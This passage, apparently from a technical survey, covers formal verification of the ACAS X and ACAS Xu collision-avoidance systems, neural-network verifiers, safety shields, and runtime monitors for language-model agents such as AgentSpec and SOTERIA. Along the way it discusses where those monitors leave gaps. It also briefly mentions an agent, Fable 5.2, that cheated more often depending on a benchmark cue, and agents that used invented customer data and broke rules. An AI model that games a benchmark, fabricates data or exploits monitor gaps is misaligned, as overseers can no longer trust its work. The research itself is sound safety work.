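One of the counterexamples shows how strict the check can be. The intruder is 1,000 feet above the aircraft and descending, only 150 feet away horizontally, and the table gives no advisory. In the model, the pilot then climbs toward the intruder for one second before receiving an advisory to descend, which the pilot follows from then on. About half a minute later, the aircraft are 99.84 feet apart vertically, about two inches under the 100-foot vertical threshold for a near mid-air collision. ACAS X would have had about 30 chances to change its advisory by then.

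The developers tested many of the counterexamples in the complete system, and later advisories resolved many of them. They told Jeannin and colleagues that the original condition was too strict for their purposes. The researchers therefore defined an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe or later advisories can still make it safe. To prove that an advisory was safeable, they calculated the highest and lowest paths the aircraft could take before a second advisory takes effect, then checked whether a stronger advisory or a reversal would still work.

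With this condition, they checked all 648 billion points again under 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the combination. The calculations took about eight days on a 480-core cluster.

The remaining cases are more worrying because the method finds no second advisory that would keep the aircraft safe after the first. In one, both aircraft are descending, and the intruder starts 300 feet higher and descends faster. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. By the time a second advisory could take effect, even the strongest descent, 2,500 feet per minute, is too slow to keep the aircraft clear of the intruder. An initial advisory to climb would have worked. The researchers turned such cases into short test encounters for the developers. Not all of these counterexamples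 are real dangers, because the method must fix the second advisory in advance, whereas ACAS X can choose one after seeing what the pilot has done.

### An intruder that maneuvers

Real intruders don't always fly straight, especially if their pilots are also trying to avoid a collision. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats the encounter as a two-player game. The intruder may change its vertical acceleration, up to a limit *c*, any number of times, and the aircraft has to stay safe whatever the intruder does.

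The winning strategy is to add the intruder's maximum acceleration to the pilot's own. Suppose the intruder can accelerate up or down at an eighth of gravity. If the pilot accelerates upward at three eighths of gravity instead of a quarter, the two aircraft still move apart with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, so the old safe region still applies and 4,940 feet is still enough. The strategy works only if the aircraft can out-accelerate the intruder, and no such guarantee is possible against a more agile one.

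In another version of the game, the intruder can change the closing speed between zero and some maximum, so the safe region has to work for every speed in that range. In the example, 4,940 feet remains enough as long as the closing speed never exceeds 800 feet per second. The intruder cannot turn around and chase the aircraft. Cleaveland and colleagues had not yet combined changes in closing speed with advisories that rely on a later correction.

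The game proofs are also weaker in one respect, because they show only that the pilot always has some way to avoid the intruder, whereas the original proof covers every way of complying with an advisory. A pilot who does only the minimum needed to comply may not be safe, so someone would have to make sure that pilots, or an autopilot, follow the winning strategy.

### What carries over to learned policies

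The proof does not depend on how ACAS X chose the advisory. A climb that begins 5,000 feet from the intruder has the same effect whether the advice came from hand-written rules, an optimized table, a neural network or random choice. Because the proof concerns only the action and the motion that follows, using it does not require explaining a network's weights. Jeannin and colleagues suggest using the method for systems based on machine learning.

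The proof also stays valid when the policy changes. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues had first compared their safe regions with an earlier version of the table, at 4,461,600 head-on points. For the next version, they only had to repeat the comparison. A retrained network would also need a new comparison but no new proof about flight. That comparison would be harder because a network has no finite list of entries to check. The researchers also discussed an alternative with the ACAS X developers, which is to use the safe regions in flight and replace any advisory that fails its condition.

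Another advantage is that the safe regions come from a different model than the Markov decision process used to compute the table. If the designers had misjudged how often pilots turn or climb, the mistake would affect the table but not the regions. But both models take their figures for pilots' delays and accelerations from earlier research for ACAS X, so an error there could affect both.

A proof like this requires someone to supply a small set of actions, equations for what each action does, and an exact definition of harm. The model covers 16 ACAS X advisories, each described by a direction and a vertical speed. A few equations predict the motion, and two distances define a near collision. An agent that edits files or sends email can write any text, so its possible actions are practically unlimited, and any safe region would have to cover whole classes of them.

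For file editing, the rules of the file system could replace the equations of motion. Deleting or overwriting a file could count as safe if a backup holds its current version and the agent has no permission to change the backup. One could then prove that people can restore the file, whatever the agent writes. Such an edit resembles a safeable advisory because a later action can correct it if it is bad. But another program might read the damaged file before anyone restores it, so the proof would cover data loss but not every consequence of a bad edit.

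Email is harder because nobody can take back a message once someone has read it. One possible safe region for sending email is the set of states in which every recipient is entitled to see every file the agent has read. If the agent has no other source of confidential information, a message sent from this region can't reveal a secret to the wrong person, whatever it says. This would close the gap left by permissions that are harmless separately but not together, but it would produce many false alarms. After reading a single personnel file, the agent could no longer email most colleagues, even to arrange lunch.

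Such a condition also covers only where information goes. Whether a message misleads its reader or leads them to do something harmful depends on how people respond to words, and no equations describe that the way equations of motion describe an aircraft.

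## Verifying a neural network that replaces the lookup table

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. It exists both as a table and as a set of neural networks, so researchers can compare the two on the same task. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) report in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* that the first tables would have filled hundreds of gigabytes. The developers thinned them to 2 gigabytes, which may still be too much for certified aircraft computers, and then trained networks to imitate the smaller tables. The networks need only a few megabytes.

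There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network receives five numbers: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

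Jeannin and colleagues could check the ACAS X table one grid point at a time. A network gives an answer for every combination of values in its input range, so checking it requires reasoning about whole ranges of inputs at once.

### A network as a constraint problem

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units (rectified linear units) in six layers. A ReLU unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up. If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on, and otherwise it outputs 0. Here is a network with one input *x*, two such units and one output *y*:

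*u*₁ = max(0, *x*)

*u*₂ = max(0, −*x*)

*y* = *u*₁ + *u*₂

To prove that *y* stays below 1.5 whenever *x* is between −1 and 1, a solver searches for a violation, meaning values that satisfy the three equations together with −1 ≤ *x* ≤ 1 and *y* ≥ 1.5. If there are none, the property holds for every input in the range.

The difficulty comes from the two maximums. Once the solver assumes that a unit is on (passing its sum along) or off (giving 0), only linear equations and inequalities remain, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, solves those quickly. Two units give four cases:

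| First unit | Second unit | What follows | Largest possible *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | *x* ≥ 0 and *y* = *x* | 1 |
| off | on | *x* ≤ 0 and *y* = −*x* | 1 |
| on | on | *x* = 0 | 0 |
| off | off | *x* = 0 | 0 |

The output never reaches 1.5, so the property holds. But each additional unit doubles the number of cases, so 300 units give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Solvers can often skip most of the cases by calculating bounds. If *x* is between −1 and 1, each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. That bound would rule out an output of 2.5 without checking any case. It is too loose to rule out 1.5, because it doesn't account for the two units being unable to both output 1 for the same *x*. The solver therefore splits the range at 0, which leaves two cases to check instead of four. For positive *x*, the second unit outputs 0, so *y* is at most 1. The same holds for negative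 *x* with the units swapped.

### What Reluplex proved

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) added a second shortcut. Its solver, also called Reluplex, starts with values that may break some of the constraints and repairs them one at a time. Suppose the question is whether some *x* between 0 and 1 gives an output *y* of at least 0.5. Reluplex sets everything to 0, finds that *y* is too small and raises it to 0.5. Then *u*₁ and *x* must also be 0.5. The second unit's sum is now −0.5, so its output stays at 0 and all the constraints hold. Reluplex has found its answer without splitting any unit into cases. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times.

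Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, including these:

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
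| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested | Ran out of time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated in the one network tested | 11 hours |

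For the second property in the table, Reluplex split cases about 1.5 million times across 41 networks, a tiny fraction of what the number of possible cases suggests. But no known method is fast on all networks, because the general problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues proved this by showing how to turn any formula of a standard kind that SAT solvers handle into a network and a property to verify.

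The violation in the last row was a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property failed in 35 networks because it was too strict. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and slow. But the networks' scores strongly favor repeating the previous advice, and the developers decided that this was acceptable.

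Reluplex also calculates with rounded numbers, because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error and corrected it when it grew, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

### From one decision to a whole flight

Each of the ten properties is about a single decision, so a network that always advises a turn when the intruder is straight ahead may still advise it too late or reverse it a second later.

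The safe regions from the previous section can close this gap. If a network always gives a safeable advisory when one exists, an aircraft that starts in a safeable situation never gets into a near mid-air collision, as long as the assumptions about the motion hold. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) used Reluplex to check this condition for nine networks they had trained on a highly simplified version of ACAS X's vertical advice.

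The borders of the safeable regions are curved, and Reluplex can only handle straight ones. So Julian and colleagues replaced each curve with short straight lines, always making the unsafe side larger. They also cut the regions into thin slices and used Reluplex to search each slice for unsafe advisories from the network. If it finds none, the whole slice is proved safe, including the situations between grid points that the check of the table had to leave out.

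The 42,032 questions took 11 hours and produced 3,957 counterexamples, in about 9% of the slices. Some of these may be false alarms, since the networks don't receive the closing speed and the regions have to be based on the worst one. Even so, the condition failed far too often to conclude that the flights were safe.

### Working backward from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed whole flights with the original 45 networks. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. The rounded system has only finitely many inputs, so it behaves like a large table again. One can find its outputs by running the network on each input, whatever the network's size or internal structure.

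Going forward from every possible start would take too long, so they started from the collisions:

1. Take a group of similar situations in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other, and choose one of the five advisories as the last one given.
2. Calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier situations, and discard any where the advice would have been different.
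4. Repeat from the situations that are left.

If no situations are left, the rounded system can't reach that group of collisions. If the search gets back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, when ACAS Xu is not yet active, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

Bak and Tran made assumptions that favor the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows all advice exactly and immediately. With positions rounded to 500-foot steps, they had 1,267,200 groups of collisions to check. The search usually found a path to one of them in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such encounters with the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided.

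In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but by then it is too late. In a second, more worrying encounter, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turns it back. In a third, the advice changes from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the angle to it jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. A tiny change in position thus becomes a huge change in the network's input, which Bak and Tran suspect is why the advice changes.

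Simulation is a weak substitute for this backward search. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million random encounters when both aircraft were at the same altitude. When one aircraft was climbing or descending relative to the other, they found fewer than one per 15 million. In 150 million of these encounters, no aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second collided, yet the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

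### The restriction that restored safety

Most of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran limited the aircraft controlled by the network to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, they then proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million groups. The collision at 964 feet per second shows that the minimum speed could not have been much lower.

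This is a severe restriction, since 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners normally cruise. The proof also covers only the rounded system, so an operator who wanted the guarantee would have to keep the rounding during flight and accept slightly worse advice.

The guarantee also depends on the intruder flying straight. Sheikhi and Bak simulated a million encounters for each of several kinds of intruder. About 0.0008% ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight, compared with 0.04% to 0.06% when it turned steadily, which is at least 50 times as high.

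The networks were an early prototype that aircraft won't carry, so these results don't show that the finished ACAS Xu is unsafe. Bak and Tran didn't run their search on the table, so we don't know how many of the collisions came from the compression and how many from the table itself.

### How far the tools have come

The ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested are now routine to check. In later work, they applied four of them to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 checks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved the property in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47. One of the three tools, Vibecheck, was built by its developers in two months with Claude Code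 and came second in the whole competition.

The best tools mostly calculate bounds as in the two-unit example, but they compute tighter bounds, run on graphics processors and choose carefully where to split. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for it. But each of these properties concerned small changes to one picture, in some cases to a single pixel, whereas the ACAS Xu properties cover large parts of the airspace. A tool that can verify a very large network over a small range of inputs may fail on a much smaller network over a wide range.

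The type of network matters too. Language models are transformers, and the competition included two transformers that classify images, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Given 100 seconds per picture, α,β-CROWN could prove only 123 of 200 properties, even though the properties allowed each color value to change by just 1/255. This result understates what the tool can do, because its developers had designed the test and removed the easiest pictures. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That result is doubtful, because the test's designers had also removed the pictures with known counterexamples, so a tool that reported every property as proved would have got the same score.

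False proofs are a practical problem. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed violation; the winner did so once. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, like the certificates that SAT solvers produce. Until then, users have to trust large and rapidly changing programs.

### Learned policies in a planning domain

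For a learned planning policy, the domain model gives the result of every action, as the equations of motion do for aircraft, and the network only chooses among the applicable actions. With the imaginary rover's eight states, a model checker could run the network in each state and follow the action it picks. This checks less than a search of the whole domain model, because it skips actions the policy never chooses. The policy can be safe even if some of those actions are dangerous.

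Larger problems have too many states for this, especially if they include quantities such as battery charge. Marcel Vinzent, Jörg Hoffmann and colleagues developed policy predicate abstraction for such cases. It groups states by a few facts, such as whether the rover is at base and whether its charge is below 10%. For any two groups and any action, a solver checks whether the first group contains a state where the network chooses that action and the action leads to the second group. The domain model supplies the action's effects, and checking the network's choice is the kind of problem Reluplex solves.

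If no chain of groups leads from the start to a dangerous state, the policy is safe. If one does, it may be a false alarm, because one link may require a full battery and the next a half-empty one. The method then adds facts to make the groups smaller and tries again.

A related approach trains a second network to mark out a safe region. The verifier has to prove that the region contains no forbidden state and that the policy never leads out of it, which is the same kind of argument as in the aircraft proof. The 2026 competition had 12 problems of this type, each with a state described by two to six numbers. Three tools settled all of them, proving six and refuting six. For these problems, the tools already provide guarantees about entire runs, but the networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and someone had to supply a model of the system and a definition of the forbidden states.

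### Too large to verify

Language models are out of reach of these methods for two reasons, and the first is size. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* and other work from 2026 tackles transformers, but only ones that are small by current standards. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reaches the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The method tries to show that the model's next token (a word or part of one) stays the same when the numbers representing the input change slightly. At one size of change, it succeeded for 20 of the 50 samples.

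Even those results are not strict proofs. The method's bounds were sometimes too narrow even with a safety factor of 1.5. A factor of 2 left no false results in 450 tests. By the 3/*n* rule, 450 independent tests without an error would still be compatible with an error rate of 0.7%. GPT-3, released in 2020, was already about 1,400 times as large as this GPT-2. An agent also produces many tokens in a run, each of which becomes part of the input for the next.

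Bak and Tran's method works for networks of any size, but only if the set of inputs is small enough to check each one. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. Rounding can reduce the number of distances to check because 5,010 feet and 5,020 feet call for nearly the same advice. Nobody knows how to group sentences similarly, so that all the sentences in a group call for the same action.

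Better tools may well overcome the problem of size. Over nine years, the time for some checks fell from hours or days to under two minutes, and language models now help write the verifiers. NP-completeness doesn't rule out further progress, since SAT is also NP-complete and solvers still handle many enormous formulas. But about a quarter of the ACAS Xu checks found a violation, and a perfect tool would have found the same violations, only sooner.

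Training can make more properties true, but so far it has also reduced accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained to be provably stable when each color value changes by up to 8/255. These classifiers got about 57% of the test pictures right, while ordinary classifiers get well over 90%. The verifier could prove stability for about 35% of the pictures.

### Nothing precise to prove

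The second reason is that nobody has formally specified which texts or tool calls are acceptable. For example, no definition of a misleading email is as exact as the definition of a near mid-air collision, which is given in feet.

The safeNLP part of the competition shows how researchers currently get around this. It concerns small networks that classify sentences, for instance to recognize when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. The designers took a sentence and generated variations with typing errors, replaced words or different phrasing. A language model turned each version into 30 numbers, the coordinates of a point. The designers then drew the smallest box around all these points, and the property to verify was that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

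Two tools settled all 1,080 of these properties, each within 20 seconds, proving 418 and refuting 662. The tools are already good enough for this task, and a faster verifier wouldn't fix the remaining problems, which come from how the box represents the meaning. Most points in a box don't correspond to any sentence, so a violation may never occur in practice. A new phrasing of the question may lie outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and a sentence with a different meaning may lie inside it. The proof also leaves out the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

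Another way around the problem is to let a second network define what is acceptable. In one of the competition's tasks, one network generates an image of a road with a vehicle at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the image. The property to prove is that the estimate roughly matches the requested distance. The best tools proved this in 8 of 21 cases and refuted it in 12. A future tool could similarly prove that a judge model accepts everything an agent writes. This would be an exact statement about two networks, but it would not guarantee that the agent's texts are good, because the judge could wrongly accept some of them.

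Some requirements for tool calls are easy to formalize, such as never issuing a refund above $100. A perfect verifier could prove that a network obeys this limit on every prompt, but the harness can already enforce the same limit for any network. A requirement precise enough to verify is often precise enough for the harness to enforce.

Perfect verification tools would be most useful for properties that compare two runs. Katz and colleagues already compared two copies of a network to check whether similar inputs always give similar outputs, though they could prove this only for small networks. With a language model, a verifier could check whether mentioning a benchmark in the prompt, like the line that changed how often Fable 5.2 cheated, ever changes the agent's tool calls on any task. This requires defining when two calls are the same, but not what makes an action good. A harness can't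 enforce this property by looking at a single run. A proof would rule out that the agent behaves well only when it sees that line, but an agent that cheats every time would also pass.

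## Blocking unsafe actions while the agent runs

A harness that blocks every refund above $100 acts as a runtime monitor, a program that checks each action before it takes effect. Reinforcement learning researchers, who train agents by trial and error, usually call such a monitor a shield.

To keep an agent safe, a monitor has to detect a bad action before it takes effect, and a safe alternative has to exist at that moment. A parked rover can always stay where it is, but an aircraft in flight has to keep moving, so a monitor that blocks a descent has to verify that climbing or leveling off will still work.

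### The states that can be kept safe

The agent's earlier actions determine whether a safe alternative exists. Suppose the imaginary rover has a new map with five states. In the state "lost", which the rover must never enter, it has tipped over or run out of power. Some actions have two possible outcomes because the wheels may slip.

| State | Actions and where they can lead |
|---|---|
| base | wait → base; drive out → plain |
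| plain | go back → base; climb → ridge |
| ridge | go back → plain; take the shortcut → base or gully |
| gully | wait → lost; climb out → plain or lost |
| lost | none |

The gully lies in permanent shadow, so a rover that waits there runs out of power, and one that climbs out may tip over. A rover in the gully isn't lost yet, but it is in a dead end because no action guarantees its survival.

A monitor that checks only whether the next state could be "lost" will allow the shortcut, because the shortcut leads to base or the gully. If the rover slides into the gully, the monitor will block both actions there. Blocking both has the same effect as waiting, so the rover will still be lost.

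The monitor should instead keep the rover inside the largest set *W* of permitted states in which every state has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in *W*. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article, calls this set the winning region and explains how to find it by working backward from the forbidden states:

*W*₀ = all states that are not forbidden

*W*ₖ₊₁ = the states in *W*ₖ with an action whose possible outcomes all lie in *W*ₖ

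For the rover, this takes three steps:

1. Start with base, plain, ridge and gully.
2. Remove the gully, because both of its actions can lead to "lost".
3. Check the other three again. The rover can wait at base and go back from the plain and the ridge, so all three stay and the calculation ends.

The monitor now allows every action that cannot lead out of the set, so it blocks only the shortcut. If a rockfall closed the way back from the ridge, the shortcut would be the only action left there. The next round would then remove the ridge from the set, and the monitor would forbid climbing it.

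Using the largest such set minimizes blocking. The set containing only base also meets the condition, but a monitor that used it would never let the rover leave. The computing time grows in proportion to the map's size, and according to the review, current methods can handle models with billions of states. These methods still depend on the model, so if the map omits the gully, the monitor will allow the shortcut. The safe regions for aircraft play the same role, but researchers had to derive them from equations of motion because positions and speeds vary continuously.

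Sometimes the set is empty or too small to be useful, for instance if the wheels can slip anywhere. A shield can then accept a small risk. It allows an action if the probability of reaching a forbidden state within a certain number of steps stays below a limit, assuming the agent acts as carefully as possible afterwards. In the review's test, a simulated delivery drone flew in gusty wind with limits of 0%, 3% and 5% over 20 steps. With the limit at zero, the drone learned to take a long detour around a building. With a limit of 3% or 5%, it learned to fly between the buildings, and it learned faster and earned a higher reward than with the zero limit or no shield.

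However, such a limit applies to each decision separately. A drone that takes ten actions, each with a 3% risk of crashing, has about a 26% chance of crashing at least once, even though the shield correctly approved each action.

### Somewhere safe to stop

Braking is usually a safe alternative for a train if it starts early enough. Suppose a train is moving at 20 meters per second and its brakes can slow it by 1 meter per second every second. It needs 20² / 2 = 200 meters to stop. If the monitor checks only once per second and the train could be accelerating at 0.5 meters per second squared, the train may travel 20.25 meters and reach 20.5 meters per second before the next check. Stopping then takes another 210 meters, so the monitor has to brake now if the red signal is less than about 230 meters away.

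A fallback that starts late may be worthless. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a faulty controller that would already have taken an unsafe action by the time a monitor detected that the surroundings didn't match the assumptions. With another model in that paper, the fallback could instead brake for no reason.

The Remote Agent could fall back on its idle state because Deep Space 1 was coasting through empty space and could safely wait for a new plan.

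An agent that handles refunds may have no such state. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a flight and return the money, and the agent cancels first. If the refund exceeds the agent's limit, the monitor blocks it, but stopping at this point leaves the customer with neither the flight nor the money. Restoring the reservation may be impossible if someone else has taken the seat, which would leave the agent in the same position as the rover in the gully.

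The harness can avoid this by checking the refund limit before it allows the cancellation. If both records are in one database, it can also make both changes in a single transaction, so that either both happen or neither does. Otherwise, someone authorized to approve the refund has to be available.

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) proves that a machine's fallback can make up for a bad decision if the decision has had no permanent physical effect, for example because the monitor caught the command before it reached the motors. Similarly, a harness can reject a proposed cancellation without doing any harm, but a completed one may be permanent.

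### Monitors derived from proofs

For machines that move, engineers can derive the monitor's conditions from a safety proof. *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover* (Mitsch, 2018) describes one such method, ModelPlex. Engineers first prove that a mathematical model of the machine and its controller is safe. The proof deals with the differential equations in advance, leaving only arithmetic conditions on the sensor readings, the commands and their recent history. A monitor can check these during operation without simulating motion. For the train, one condition would compare the distance to the signal with the 230 meters the train needs.

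One set of ModelPlex's conditions tests whether a command is among those the proof covers, so the controller can be an unverified neural network. Another tests whether the machine is moving as the model predicts, which would reveal, for instance, that the brakes are weaker than assumed and the proof no longer applies.

When the monitor rejects a command, something else has to control the machine. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex to Simplex, an older design that switches to a safe fallback after a veto. In an aircraft, a complicated or learned controller could fly most of the time, with a much simpler backup that can only return to level flight at a safe speed. The monitor has to switch while the backup can still recover the aircraft, so it can allow the main controller to do more when the backup is more capable. Replacing unsafe ACAS X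 advisories in flight would work much the same way.

A blocked action may have several safe alternatives, some much better than others. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that shields commonly pick a safe action at random or use a fixed fallback, without considering how this affects the rest of the task. Their shield instead chooses by simulating safe continuations in a model of the environment.

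Looking ahead takes time, and a car on a highway has little of it. *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* describes a shield for automated driving that updates its formal model with the current traffic and searches only as far as the next check, which keeps the search short. But a car can be safe until the next check and then have no safe action left. A short search is therefore enough only if there is another reason to expect a safe action at that point, such as enough distance to brake.

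### A train that has to recognize signals

A monitor that can always brake may still fail because it doesn't detect that braking is needed. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in a simulated railway yard. A neural network looked for signals in images taken from videos of the real track. The steering followed a formal model, written in the B language, that the researchers had already verified on the assumption that the train always recognizes signals correctly. They ran the simulation in ProB, the tool that Siemens uses to check its track data.

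They tried two safeguards. One was a shield with a map of the signals. It ignored any signal that the network reported in the wrong place, and it stopped the train if the network reported none where there should be one. The other was a conventional image-processing program that examined each reported signal and rejected it if the expected shapes were missing. Each combination ran 500 times:

| Safeguards | Distance traveled (model units) | Runs without a dangerous situation |
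|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 100% |
| Image check | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Shield with map | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| Both | 216.8 | 63.0% |

Without safeguards, the train soon stopped at a signal that didn't exist and never moved again, which was safe but useless. The shield got the train moving, but 17% of runs then led to a dangerous situation.

Adding the image check to the shield made the train less safe, because the check also rejected real signals. Replaying the runs in ProB revealed cases where the network correctly recognized a signal that allowed the train to proceed, and the signal then changed back to stop. If the image check rejected the new detection, the shield no longer stepped in and the train could run past the signal. The experiment shows that adding a second safeguard can reduce safety, but its percentages are weak evidence about trains in service because the network was a custom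 model with many false detections.

Shields are easier to build when the network chooses actions and the monitor gets exact positions from another source. In *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models*, Vu (2025) describes such a case, a simulated highway-driving agent he studied with Jannik Dunkelau and Michael Leuschel. A formal model running in ProB determined which actions the agent could take. Adding Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, an established formal model of safe driving, to the shield made the driving safer.

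### The verifier tax

AgentSpec, a monitor for language-model agents, uses rules that specify a type of call and a condition to test before the call goes ahead. Dantas and colleagues consider monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on such agents, and cite a study in which it reduced a household agent's unsafe actions by 65%. They point out that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

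Blocking an unsafe action doesn't complete the task, so the useful measure is the safe success rate, the share of tasks the agent completes correctly without violating any rule. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this rate for two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 165 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. In some runs, a second call to the same model checked each proposed action and could send it back with an explanation, up to three times. After that, the harness carried out the last proposal anyway.

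For GPT-OSS-20B on shop tasks, these checks blocked 94% of the non-compliant actions the model proposed. Yet the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings, ranging from 0% to 2.6% without a checker and from 0% to 5.3% with one. The agents reached the customer's goal in up to 29% of airline tasks, but nearly always broke a rule on the way.

The 94% figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. The checkers flagged a problem only about 1.2 times per attempt on average. If they had caught 94% of all violations, fewer than one attempt in ten should have contained a missed violation. But GPT-OSS-20B used invented or otherwise ungrounded data, such as customer numbers it hadn't obtained from any record, in 94% of its attempts in the shop. The checkers probably didn't flag most of these as violations. Sah and colleagues recommend using an ordinary program instead to check whether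 each identifier appeared in an earlier tool result.

Attempts in which the checker rejected something reached the customer's goal almost as often as attempts with no rejections or errors (18.7% against 21.3%), so these results don't show that blocking made the agents fail. The models rarely completed a task within the rules even when nothing blocked them. Agents with a checker and a separate planning step used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, an increase Sah and colleagues call the "verifier tax". Dantas and colleagues warn that the result comes from a single study and needs replication. Much stronger models are also now available.

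### Checking the plan and then each step

An agent given the rules in advance can often avoid actions that a monitor would block. For example, in *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a plan, the program verifier Dafny checks it, and a monitor then checks each tool call while the agent carries out the plan.

In their running example, a customer wants to cancel reservation RES123. Two of the airline's rules are that the agent must first confirm that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip, and that the booking must be less than a day old. (The full rules also allow some older bookings.) The model writes its plan as a state machine, a set of stages with conditions for moving from one to the next:

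1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked.
3. If it was 24 hours or less, cancel. Otherwise, refuse.

The plan never checks whether the customer has already flown. SOTERIA has that rule as a formula about the record of all calls, where "No-Flown" is the tool that makes the check:

∀ cancellation *c* ∃ No-Flown call *c*′: *c*′ came before *c* ∧ both concern the same reservation ∧ *c*′ returned "true"

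Dafny checks every path through the plan and every result that the tools could return. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the list of No-Flown calls is empty, so no suitable *c*′ exists and the formula is false. SOTERIA rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool, and reports the broken rule to the model. A plan that made the call but ignored its result would also fail, because Dafny would find the case where the tool returns "false" and the plan still cancels.

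Even with a correct plan, the model may try to cancel too early. The monitor adds the proposed call to the record of calls so far and evaluates the same formula. It finds no earlier No-Flown call, blocks the cancellation and tells the model to make that call first. The model does so, the tool returns "true", and the monitor allows the second attempt to cancel.

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 207 tasks with four models. It had no violations, and its average safe success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative for each model and benchmark. These are the safe success rates for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6:

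| Tasks | No monitor | AgentSpec | SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52% | 56% | 88% |
| Shop | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

The monitor enforces the same formulas used to count violations, so the absence of violations is not very surprising. The higher success rate is more informative. Comparing the results with those of a version without the monitor roughly separates the monitor's effect from that of the verified plans. On the airline tasks, adding the monitor to verified plans raised the safe success rate of GPT-5.4-mini from 50% to 60%, and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 38% to 62%. So blocking actions can help an agent complete tasks safely if it has a plan to return to.

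Some of the improvement has little to do with safety. Without SOTERIA, Opus 4.6 often gathered everything it needed for a shop task and then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the change. A plan that specified the next action solved this.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because the main results come from one attempt per task. When He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer chances to repair each plan, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. SOTERIA still had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged more than four per run. SOTERIA also costs more in conversations, because the model writes a new plan after every message from the customer. With Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about $0.80 instead of $0.32.

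### What SOTERIA takes on trust

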